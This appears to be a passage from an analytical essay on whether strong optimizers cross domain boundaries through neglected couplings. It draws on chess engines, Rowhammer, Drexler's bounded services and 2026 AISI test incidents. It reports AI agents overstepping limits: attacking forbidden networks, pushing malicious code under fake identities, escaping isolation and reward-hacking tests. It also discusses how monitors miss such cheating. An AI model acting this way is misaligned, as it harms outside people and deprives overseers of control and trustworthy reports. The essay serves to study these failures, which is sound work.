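The result is different if in-domain returns stay constant. When every unit of work adds r to the score, the optimizer gives up rF at any budget, so the coupling is worth using only if g exceeds rF. With r = 0.0001 and F = 1,000, the optimizer gives up 0.1, so a coupling that adds 0.01 is not worth using even with an unlimited budget. The thief on the street full of safes is in this position as long as there are more safes to open.

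In both cases, a coupling is worth using when its return per unit of cost, g/F, is higher than the return on the last units of in-domain work. The cost objection is therefore sound for tasks where more effort keeps producing more, such as processing a long queue of similar orders. It weakens as an optimizer runs out of improvements within the domain, which usually happens when the task is to improve a single design. In the simulations by Ethiraj and Levinthal, the five-module search had run out of improvements by period 100.

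In practice, F includes the cost of failed attempts. If testing a candidate coupling costs 10 and one candidate in 90 is useful, finding a useful one costs 900 on average. If using it costs another 100, F is 1,000. If the chance that a worthwhile coupling exists at all is only 1 percent, and the optimizer has to spend the full 1,000 to find out, the threshold rises from 100,000 to 10 million.

### Fragility, testing and detection

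A larger budget makes a fixed cost less important, but some costs recur with every use. A coupling may fail when conditions change, as it did for evolved circuits that experimenters heated or moved to another chip. If it fails with probability p and each failure costs h, the expected gain is

(1 − p)g − ph

With g = 0.01 and h = 1, the coupling is worth using only if it fails less than about 1 percent of the time, and more in-domain work does not change that threshold.

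Dependence between parts also increases the amount of testing required. Suppose a product has ten modules and engineers change each of them ten times. If the modules are independent, the engineers can test only the module they changed, for a total of 100 module tests. If every module depends on all the others, each change requires ten tests, or 1,000 in total. A product that rarely changes avoids most of this extra testing.

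The formula for fragility also applies to detection, with p as the chance of being caught and h as the penalty. A 1 percent chance of a penalty of 1 is enough to cancel a gain of 0.01. Obscurity protects a boundary only from optimizers below a certain budget, while monitoring backed by a penalty can deter an optimizer of any size, provided it expects to be caught and the penalty matters to its objective. However, an optimizer may be able to use part of its budget to make a coupling more reliable or its use less visible. This replaces a recurring expected loss with a one-time use of resources, which a large budget can absorb.

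### Reuse, sharing and cheaper modelling

Fixed costs matter less to an optimizer that can use the same coupling repeatedly. In the case with constant returns, a single gain of 0.01 does not justify a fixed cost of 0.1, but 11 uses gain 0.11, which does. Simon names previous experience as one of the two sources of efficiency in problem solving. Reusing the solution to a similar problem can greatly reduce or eliminate trial and error. An optimizer with a large budget will often have many similar tasks, so a coupling may be worthwhile even if the optimizer's in-domain returns never diminish.

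Reuse helps only if the coupling carries over to the next case, as Rowhammer does from one memory chip to another. If a coupling needs new adjustment each time, and the effort of adjusting it outweighs the benefit it adds, using it more often will not make it worthwhile.

Engineers can reuse modules as well. Brusoni and colleagues describe how Rolls-Royce stretched one relatively modular aircraft engine design from 42,000 to 115,000 pounds of thrust. The thrust of Pratt & Whitney's less modular JT9D rose only from 44,250 to 56,000 pounds before the company had to develop a new family of engines. Spreading a fixed cost therefore favours whatever knowledge applies to the most cases, which is not always knowledge of couplings.

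Knowledge of the whole system can still be worth the money when the technology changes. Brusoni and colleagues cite Fujitsu, which bought many of its disk drive parts from outside suppliers but kept investing in research on how the whole drive worked. That research helped the company manage the change to a new type of head that required a different product design. Fujitsu paid for more knowledge than its current products needed, and a firm that compared costs and gains one product at a time might not have done so.

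Optimizers can also learn about couplings from others. After researchers published the details of Rowhammer in 2014, later users only had to adapt those results. But solutions that stay within one domain spread too. When Ethiraj and Levinthal let ten simulated firms copy better modules from one another, the five-module search levelled off at 0.718 instead of 0.680. A firm can copy one good module by itself, whereas a design that exploits a coupling may work only if the firm copies both parts.

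AI could weaken the cost objection by making all this work cheaper, even if the cost of cross-domain modelling falls no faster than that of in-domain work. Suppose an organization can afford 20,000 units of work and faces the threshold of about 100,000. If the cost of every kind of work falls to a sixth, the organization can buy 120,000 units with the same money, and the coupling is worth using. With constant returns, a uniform fall in costs wouldn't affect whether the coupling is worth using, so cross-domain modelling would have to become cheaper relative to in-domain work.

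There is little evidence on which kind of effort has fallen faster. The methods that Komarnicki and colleagues review have cut the effort of finding the interactions among 1,000 variables by a factor of perhaps a hundred, and this saving does not extend to the work inside each group of variables. But the methods need a score that a computer can calculate. Gruet reports faster design of whole radio-chip layouts, but similar programs may speed up the design of single components just as much. Physical couplings, such as the disturbance between memory rows, can also remain hard to model after years of study.

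There is some reason to expect the effort of crossing boundaries to fall faster. Much of the effort in joint work goes into bringing specialists from different fields together and getting them to understand one another. One AI that knows both fields can avoid most of this. It still has to take measurements when nobody has recorded how the two systems affect each other. Crossing should therefore become easy sooner in software, where an optimizer can read the code on both sides and run thousands of tests, than in domains where each test requires a physical experiment.

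## Couplings an optimizer cannot reach

More resources make a coupling easier to use, but they don't help an optimizer that has no action affecting the coupling or no information that it exists. Engineers can also build a boundary so that disturbances on one side don't affect the other. Any of these obstacles may keep even a very powerful optimizer inside its domain.

### Search limited to legal moves

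A chess engine compares millions of positions before it moves, or billions with more computing power. It generates those positions by applying the rules of chess, so every plan it considers is a sequence of legal moves. A longer search brings it closer to the best legal move, but never leads it to consider bribing its opponent, as a human player could.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes two DeepMind programs that handle this limit differently. AlphaZero uses the rules to exclude illegal moves throughout its search. MuZero learns its own model of the game from experience and checks whether moves are legal only at the start of its search, in the actual board position. Deeper in the search, it relies on its network having learned to avoid moves that never occurred in training.

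*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined such searches in Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The searches included impossible moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after the game had ended. The share of positions beyond the end of the game rose as the end approached and as the search got larger. Although its planning strayed outside the rules, MuZero still couldn't play an illegal move, because of the check on the real board.

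Limiting an optimizer's actions does not necessarily limit what those actions can affect. Thompson's search could only choose the values of 1,800 bits, and a Rowhammer program needs only to access its own memory, but in both cases physics determined the result. A chess engine that practises against itself is better confined because the rules determine its score as well as its moves. Suppose developers instead trained an engine on its results against people and let it choose how long to wait before each move. It would still play only legal moves, but training could favour openings that bore its opponents and delays that tire them.

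The list also restricts little when the actions are open-ended. A typical chess position allows a few dozen moves, but an assistant that can send any 200-word message from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10^600 possible actions, including offers of money. A tool that runs code adds anything a program on that computer can do.

Limits on the search space therefore hold for an optimizer with a fixed set of actions and a score calculated from the domain's own rules, however powerful it is, but not for one that writes text, runs code or learns from physical results.

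### Planners that do not know about the coupling

A planner chooses actions by predicting their results, so it can't deliberately use an effect that its predictions leave out. If the true score is X + C and the planner's model contains only X, it will choose the same state whatever C is. In the example with 10,000 choices in each subsystem, such a planner picks the separate optimum, even with a thousand times as much computing power. At that optimum, the couplings contribute about 10 of a possible 100,000.

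MuZero provides some evidence that more search can't make up for a poor model. In Go, its learned model did as well as a perfect simulator, even in searches about 100 times as long as those in training. Across 57 Atari games, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and much longer searches did slightly worse. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* suggests that errors in the learned model are the likely reason. Another reason may be that MuZero already played these games well with almost no search.

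However, an optimizer can trigger a coupling without knowing about it. In the invented machine with a neglected cubic term, a planner that knows only the first term will raise x as high as it can, and at x = 100 the output is 11 times what the planner expected. If the neglected term represented damage to a neighbouring system instead of extra output, the same plan would cause a lot of it.

The surprise also shows that the model is incomplete. A planner that updates its model after each result will soon include the cubic term, just as MuZero learned how its games work without being given the rules. A planner based on a language model may not need the experiment, since its training data may include published research on the coupling.

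A planner with a fixed model that omits a coupling therefore cannot use that coupling deliberately. But if the planner keeps learning, its ignorance gives no lasting protection unless the coupling's effects are too small or too rare to show up in the data.

### Agents that do not look for the highest score

A planner with a complete model might still not search for the best state. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that capable agents need not do so. Turner criticized designs in which one part of a system, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, scores them. An actor that aims for the highest possible score has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. Turner was about 95 percent confident that developers would not produce a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter.

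Turner contrasts two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first cares about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, so he gains by deceiving her. The second cares about working hard itself. When he predicts that his friends' talk about a video game will distract him in maths class, he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks away. He evaluates the plans that occur to him, but he doesn't search all possible plans for the one he would rate highest. Turner thinks a sensible agent would avoid such a search because it can foresee that some plans would fool its judgment.

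In 2023 Quintin Pope, who also works on alignment, made related objections to Yudkowsky's arguments. Pope holds that training a system on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximizing that objective, just as water tends to settle where its gravitational energy is low but doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower. Pope also rejects the comparison with computer security. Attackers adapt, so a defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, but a method of training good values usually faces no such opponent. Pope thinks the important question is whether a system steers toward or away from situations that would break its values, and people generally steer away from them. Pope accepts that a sufficiently bad failure would make the misaligned AI an adversary.

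If Turner and Pope are right, agents may exert much less optimization power than the argument assumes. An agent that takes the best of eight plans exerts about three bits of optimization. If one plan in a million uses a certain coupling, the agent will use it in at most eight decisions per million. But training can change the habits that generate the plans, and then the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

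Some critics replied that many agent designs do contain a planner that searches for whatever scores highest, even if that means exploiting flaws. Conditions after training may also expose flaws that never appeared during it. Another critic argued that developers can't avoid this kind of search when nobody has demonstrated a task and an AI can't practise it at length.

The objections also have a limit specific to couplings. Turner's agent avoids plans that only look good to it, but a real coupling actually has the effect the plan relies on. Someone who cares about working hard has no reason to reject an effect that really helps. The second child in Turner's story already acts outside the classroom, by walking away from his friends, to do better inside it. Turner and Pope give good reasons to expect some agents not to look for errors in their own evaluations. Those reasons do not apply to an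 agent that considers only a few plans but understands its surroundings well enough for one of them to use a real coupling.

### Selection on real results

Training, markets and evolution can exploit a coupling without a model of it, because they keep whatever gets good results. Suppose a hundred delivery firms choose their departure times for unrelated reasons, and a few happen to leave just before a nearby factory changes shifts. Their vans meet less traffic, which lowers their costs slightly, and over the years they gain market share even if nobody in those firms knows about the factory.

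Even a small advantage can make a rare variant common. If a variant makes up one-millionth of a population and multiplies 1 percent faster than the rest each generation, it will account for half the population after about 1,400 generations. This calculation leaves out chance, which eliminates many rare variants before they spread.

Selection can favour a variant only after it occurs. Pope explains people's liking for ice cream this way. Someone eats it, the brain's reward circuits respond, and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. In a training run of 10 million episodes, a behaviour that appears once in a billion episodes has only a 1 percent chance of ever appearing. One that appears once in a million should appear about ten times, and each reward can make it more frequent.

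Pope advises against rewarding AI systems for bad actions but concedes that avoiding this is not easy. It is especially hard with a neglected coupling, because the people or programs giving the reward detect a good result but may not identify what produced it.

Whether a planner or blind selection can find a coupling depends on different things:

| | A path of small improvements leads to the coupling | No such path |
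|---|---|---|
| The planner's model includes the coupling | Both can find it | Only the planner can find it |
| The planner's model omits it | Only blind selection can find it | Neither finds it, except by luck |

Developers often train an agent on real results and then let it plan. Such an agent can miss a coupling only if both methods miss it.

Selection is also less likely to favour a coupling if developers keep its effects out of the training score, but to do so deliberately they have to know about the coupling. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar point about helper models, which developers use to train or check a main AI system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper's flaws if the helper supplies the training signal, and less likely if the training goal is largely independent of the helper's output, as when the helper only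 inspects the finished system.

### Noise margins and redundant copies

Digital circuits can reduce the effect of a small disturbance to exactly zero. In one family of logic chips, a gate signals 0 with at most 0.4 volts, and the next gate accepts anything up to 0.8 volts as 0. The difference of 0.4 volts is the *noise margin*. Suppose a nearby wire adds 0.1 volts at each of ten gates in a row. If each gate passed its input voltage along unchanged, the signal could end up 1 volt too high. Instead, each gate produces a fresh 0 before the next disturbance arrives, so the final output is the same as if the wire weren't there.

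This protection can disappear quickly as disturbances grow. If the noise at a gate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 volts, it exceeds the margin about 6 times in 10^16. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.1 volts raises this to about 3 times in 100,000, roughly 50 billion times as often. An optimizer that can double the noise therefore has far more influence than measurements under normal conditions would suggest.

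Redundancy helps where margins fail. Suppose a system stores three copies of a bit and goes by the majority. If random disturbances flip each copy independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 1 in 1,000, this is about 3 in a million. More copies reduce it further, but they do much less against an optimizer that can choose what to disturb:

| Copies | Chance that random disturbances change the majority | Copies that a deliberate disturbance must change |
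|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 3 | about 1 in 330,000 | 2 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100 million | 3 |
| 7 | about 1 in 29 billion | 4 |

Each additional pair of copies makes random failure about 300 times rarer, but the optimizer has to change only one more copy. Even for random disturbances, the calculation is valid only if the copies fail independently. If they share a power supply that flips all of them once in 10,000 cases, the system will fail at least that often, however many copies it has.

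An *error-correcting code* achieves something similar with less storage. A common code for computer memory adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. Three flips can look like one flip somewhere else, and the code then changes a bit that was correct. Random errors seldom flip three of the same 72 bits before a repair, but a program that can aim its disturbances, as with Rowhammer, may be able to flip all three.

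Designers also protect only some quantities. Margins and error-correcting codes keep stored values correct, but they do not make every operation take the same time or draw the same power. A program that cannot change another program's data may still learn something about that data by timing the hardware they share.

This kind of isolation works against random disturbances and against an optimizer that can't exceed the margins. An optimizer can get around it by making the disturbances larger, concentrating them, or using a quantity the designers left unprotected.

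### Drexler's case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that strong optimization can make an AI system safer by confining it to its task. Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many separate services instead of one agent with broad goals. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, Drexler described a service as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

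Drexler's main example is that a race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record, because optimizing a design for one task removes whatever the task doesn't need. Similarly, an efficient translation system will not be able to plan a route for a car. An AI system needs information and computing power to plan to act through some unexpected mechanism, and if developers penalize its use of those resources, stronger optimization will tend to remove them.

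This reverses the usual argument, but Drexler requires the objective to be limited in space, time and scope, and to penalize both resource use and unintended effects. Drexler considers these conditions natural for services, and notes that developers can price computing above its market rate to shape the system.

The argument is convincing for couplings that take a lot of modelling to use. Suppose a service loses one point for each unit of computing. A coupling that adds 5 points but takes 20 units to model is not worth using. But if another coupling needs no modelling and saves 5 units, the same penalty makes it worth using. Limits on weight and space similarly push engineers to make machine parts do several jobs. A penalty for side effects would help only if someone could measure them, which is unlikely for a coupling that everybody has neglected.

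Drexler also suggests controlling what passes into and out of each system. A component can't use or pass on information that it doesn't have. For example, a system that knew physics but no language couldn't infer an encyclopedia article. This holds at any level of intelligence, as Drexler says, but only if information has no way in or out except the controlled channels. The evolved radio, for example, received signals through circuit-board tracks that nobody had intended as an input.

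Another of Drexler's proposals removes a coupling from the objective without blocking it physically. An adviser can improve results by giving better advice or by manipulating the client into following it. Suppose plan A would be worth 10 if followed and has a 50 percent chance of being followed, while plan B would be worth 8 and, with flattery, has a 90 percent chance. An AI adviser that maximizes expected results will recommend B, which scores 7.2 against 5 for A. Drexler would score advice only by its value if followed, so A would score 10 against 8 for B, and flattery would not raise either score. Someone still has to check that the plans are not harmful.

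Drexler warns that competition can undo this. If developers succeed according to the demand for their systems' advice, the market will favour appealing advice over good advice. Even if each system's training objective ignored the client's reaction, selection among systems would still favour those whose advice clients like. Drexler also expects whole systems of services to tend toward *convergent instrumental goals*, such as acquiring resources, which help with almost any aim.

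Drexler defends the same approach in his later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which condenses a series of 27 articles. He argues that bounded tasks do not create convergent instrumental goals, because finishing an assignment on time and within budget does not require acquiring ever more resources. Large projects would work as human institutions do, with competing AI systems proposing plans, people choosing among the plans with AI advice, specialized systems carrying out limited tasks, and other systems looking for problems. Drexler accepts that the classic warnings are often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, and that bounded systems can still exploit flaws in their instructions or rewards.

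A time limit prevents long campaigns, but some couplings work quickly. Rowhammer, for example, can flip a bit within the 64 milliseconds between two refreshes. Reviewers in Drexler's scheme might catch a plan that openly goes beyond its task, but they are less likely to catch a habit acquired in training that uses an effect none of them knows about.

The race-car comparison also fits current AI less well than Drexler expected in 2019. In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialized systems, whereas general language models turned out to provide many different services. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic later account, still raises the possibility that coordinated small models could outcompete large ones on narrow tasks. That would restore some of the protection. But when a company assigns a narrow task to a general model, the model keeps its knowledge of other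 fields, and the company does not pay extra for it. Drexler's argument does not cover this case, because it applies to systems that developers have optimized for one task, with a real penalty for everything else.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* also predicts that AI will increasingly write software together with proofs that the software works correctly. A proof can cover every input, including those an optimizer would choose, so it is much stronger evidence than a record of good behaviour in typical states. But it still relies on a description of the machine that runs the software. For example, a proof that one program can never change another's data assumes that reading one row of memory does not alter the next row.

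## AI agents that went outside an assigned task

If the argument applies to AI agents, more capable ones should leave their tasks more often, and by routes nobody had reason to guard when agents were weaker. Several agents left their tasks in 2026, but whether this supports the argument depends on how they got out. An *easy shortcut* is a route through a large gap in the boundary that even a modest search would find. A *rare coupling* is an effect that is negligible in almost every state, so only a strong search would find the states where it matters. Both can do harm, but only a rare coupling is evidence that strong optimization gets past boundaries that hold against weaker optimization.

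### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it set agents a *capture-the-flag* challenge, which meant finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times, with seven models and two networks. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

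AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs.

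Some of the instructions mistakenly put off limits a part of the network that the agent needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with this mistake, the model tried to attack the forbidden part anyway. In the most serious run, it tried permitted methods first. When they failed, it inferred that the target machine downloaded software from a public website, and it picked a project there without properly checking that the machine used it. This order fits the budget rule, under which an optimizer looks outside its domain once further work inside it gains little.

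The mistake does not fully explain the agents' behavior, because AISI saw similar behavior in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It says such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It also says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

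One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. AISI was assessing these agents separately, but the website coupled their runs, so the nine Mythos 5 runs may not be independent evidence.

### Replays of the attack

Anthropic and AISI both replayed the most serious run without real internet access, to see what would have made Mythos 5 stop. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures. The model began the attack in 83 percent of replays that started from early points in the run. This fell to 13 percent when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the edited transcript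 showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic hypothesizes that the model had built up a kind of "momentum".

AISI's replays began later, when the model was about to submit the malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the model relies on when a long task outgrows its memory. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four pieces added, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would do harm. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. Adding an explicit order not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 replays.

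The two sets of results look inconsistent, since a note about harm had a large effect in Anthropic's and information about a real victim had none in AISI's. Timing could explain much of the difference. Anthropic's successful edit came before the attack began, and its later edits had almost as little effect as AISI's.

The model could state the consequences correctly when asked, so ignorance of them cannot be the whole explanation. Six of the seven models in AISI's replays frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they would have said that it would harm real people. A planner may therefore accurately model what lies outside its task and still give it no weight.

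### Attack rates for eight models

To find out whether this was peculiar to one run, Järviniemi and colleagues built a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave an agent a permitted target to attack and a summary of its earlier failures. Another language model invented the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what its reasoning gave as the main obstacle when it did not:

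| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
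| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with capability, from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported this increase in September. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero in later models. Anthropic's own replays show a similar fall. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack in 0 to 13 percent of the replays, although those models were continuing a transcript Mythos 5 had written.

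The reasons for stopping help to interpret the rates. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so its rate of zero is poor evidence of restraint. The cost objection describes an agent held back by difficulty, and such an agent may go further once it becomes more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the rates increased from older models to newer ones. Opus 5.5 also never attempted a delivery, but its reasoning mostly cited the limits of the task, which is a reason that greater capability does not by itself remove.

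XenoSpectrum notes that Anthropic and AISI interpret the later improvement differently. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Doubts about realism can also increase attacks. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet.

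This kind of simulation measures whether an agent will try a route, but not whether the route would work. A language model invented the result of each step, so the 60 percent rate doesn't show how often leaving the task would have brought a real advantage.

Low rates also add up over many tasks. If an agent attempts a delivery in 0.3 percent of similar, independent tasks, the chance of at least one attempt is 26 percent over 100 tasks and 95 percent over 1,000. The length of a run probably matters too. Järviniemi and colleagues found that as the task went on, Mythos 5 claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated, without better evidence for it. Opus 4.8 frequently ran out of room for its transcript, and they think its rate might have been higher in longer tests. These are side observations, and isolating the effect of search would require giving the same model the same tasks with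 different budgets.

### The hardest simulated network

AISI's December 2026 test shows more about what a stronger search can find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security controls than the one a model first completed in April. AISI had not deliberately planted any way to break into it.

| Model | Completed runs | Runs in which it compromised the network |
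|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All attempts | 0 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If other runs cost about as much, the fixed cost of finding a way across a boundary would deter few people who had a reason to look for one.

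The conditions favoured the attacker. A setup error gave the model extra access at the start, no security team was watching, and the developer's safeguards were off. The result therefore does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra would get into a well-defended company from outside. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre still wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

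The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors is the most useful one for the argument about optimization. Every attack by GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so someone who had tested the network only with that model might have concluded that it was secure. The next model got in every time. The argument predicts this kind of jump, in which failed attempts by weaker optimizers don't indicate how a stronger one will do.

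More search by the same model also seems to help. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that on two earlier AISI networks, performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A newer version of Claude Mythos completed one of the networks in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier version, though with so few attempts the difference could easily be due to chance. The newer version also completed an industrial control network, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts.

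All these agents, however, were doing what AISI had asked, which was to break into the network. The tests show that stronger agents find routes that their testers did not plan and that weaker agents miss, but they do not show that these agents leave an assigned task to find them.

### Passing a test without doing the task

An agent can also leave its task without touching anyone else's computer, by passing the test of its work without doing the work. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) explains how this happens in ordinary use. A task description leaves out part of what the user wants, and the easiest plan that meets the description is one the user would have rejected. For instance, a developer who asks for a program that passes ten tests may get one that only stores the ten right answers.

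The data come from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agents' attempts at computer tasks. After cleaning, it contains 4,762 attempts by agents prompted to cheat. In 2,386 of these the agent earned its reward by cheating, in 1,164 it earned the reward properly, and in 1,212 it earned nothing. About half the attempts were successful cheats, which shows that many of the tests had gaps that current agents could find when they looked for them. It doesn't show how often agents cheat unprompted.

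Measuring how often agents cheat unprompted is hard because it requires recognizing the cheating. A language model that judged full records, including the agents' reasoning, caught 82 percent of the cheats while wrongly flagging 5 percent of honest attempts. Without the prompts and the reasoning, it caught only 44 percent. The detector that Belenky and colleagues built was far cheaper to run and did well with the reasoning visible, but caught only 9 percent without it.

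Errors of this size can hide a trend. Suppose one model cheats in 2 percent of its attempts and a stronger one in 10 percent. A judge that catches 44 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest attempts will flag 5.8 percent of the weaker model's attempts and 8.9 percent of the stronger one's. A fivefold difference in cheating then appears as an increase of about 50 percent. If the stronger model's explanations are also less open, the difference may disappear.

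### Shortcuts and rare couplings

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) discusses an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, in which its models escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a security test.

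| Case | Route | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 attacks the forbidden part of AISI's network | A link that the intended solution required | Cheap shortcut |
| Claude models reach real systems | An internet connection left open by mistake | Cheap shortcut |
| Mythos 5 targets an unrelated software project | A supposed link to the target machine | Long search for a link that it had not confirmed |
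| Agents reuse what an earlier agent left behind | A website open to all the runs | Neglected coupling, but easy to find |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromise Zero Energy | Paths that AISI had not planted | Hard to find, but part of the task |
| OpenAI's models escape isolation | A failure of the barrier itself | Depends on how the barrier failed |

In most of the cases where agents left their tasks, they had an open internet connection, which is a strong coupling to the rest of the world. AISI's testers knew about the connection, while Anthropic's had overlooked it. An agent doesn't need unusual optimization power to discover that it can reach a website. These cases resemble Yudkowsky's chess player who bribes the referee, because the only boundary was an expectation about conduct.

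Mythos 5's attempt on the software project took much more planning, but the model had only guessed at the link through which the attempt was supposed to raise its score. The attempt still burdened the people who had to deal with the code and the false identities. The argument's premises concern crossings that raise the score, but people outside a task can also be harmed when an optimizer wrongly believes that crossing will help.

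The agents that used an earlier agent's materials come closer to the predicted pattern. Two runs of a test normally have no effect on each other, so an evaluator can reasonably analyse them separately. That approximation failed once one agent chose to leave materials for the others. However, the effect of one run on another had been weak only because no agent had used it, not because it needed a rare combination of conditions to matter.

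OpenAI's incident could be the strongest example, because the models escaped a barrier built to contain them. If they did so by combining several flaws that were harmless separately, as in Soares's comparison with computer security, then strong search defeated a boundary that had looked sound. The escape was a shortcut if the barrier failed because of one careless setting. None of the other cases involves both a rare coupling and a departure from the assigned task.

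### Training, instructions and the design of the tests

The agents' training may explain their conduct better than their optimization power does. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favours finishing tasks taught Mythos 5 a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 also used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

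This evidence is indirect, because the researchers had no detailed information about the training. But an effect of training would help explain why the attack rate fell from 60 percent in Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent in Mythos 5.1. If capability alone determined how often agents leave their tasks, such a fall would be very surprising. Training and optimization power may also work together. Training affects how likely an agent is to leave its task when it finds a way out, and capability affects how many ways out it can find.

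Instructions also matter. An explicit order cut the rate of continued attacks in AISI's replays from 100 percent to 12 percent, even at a late stage. Clearer instructions would therefore prevent many departures from the task with little effort. They work best against routes somebody has thought of, such as attacks on outsiders. Nobody can name a neglected coupling in a list of forbidden actions, but a general order to affect nothing outside the test might cover it if the agent recognized the effect.

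The design of the tests also raises the rates. AISI opened the internet connection on purpose, and every scenario in its larger evaluation began after repeated failure, when agents have the most reason to leave the task. AISI (2026) concludes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Bot Mutiny reports that AISI has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls.

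Serious cases appear to be much rarer under less provocative conditions. Anthropic found its first three incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. This rate is only loosely comparable to AISI's nine in 43, because Anthropic counted only cases where a model gained access to a real system, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case as severe as the four it knew of. Its original search had missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access.
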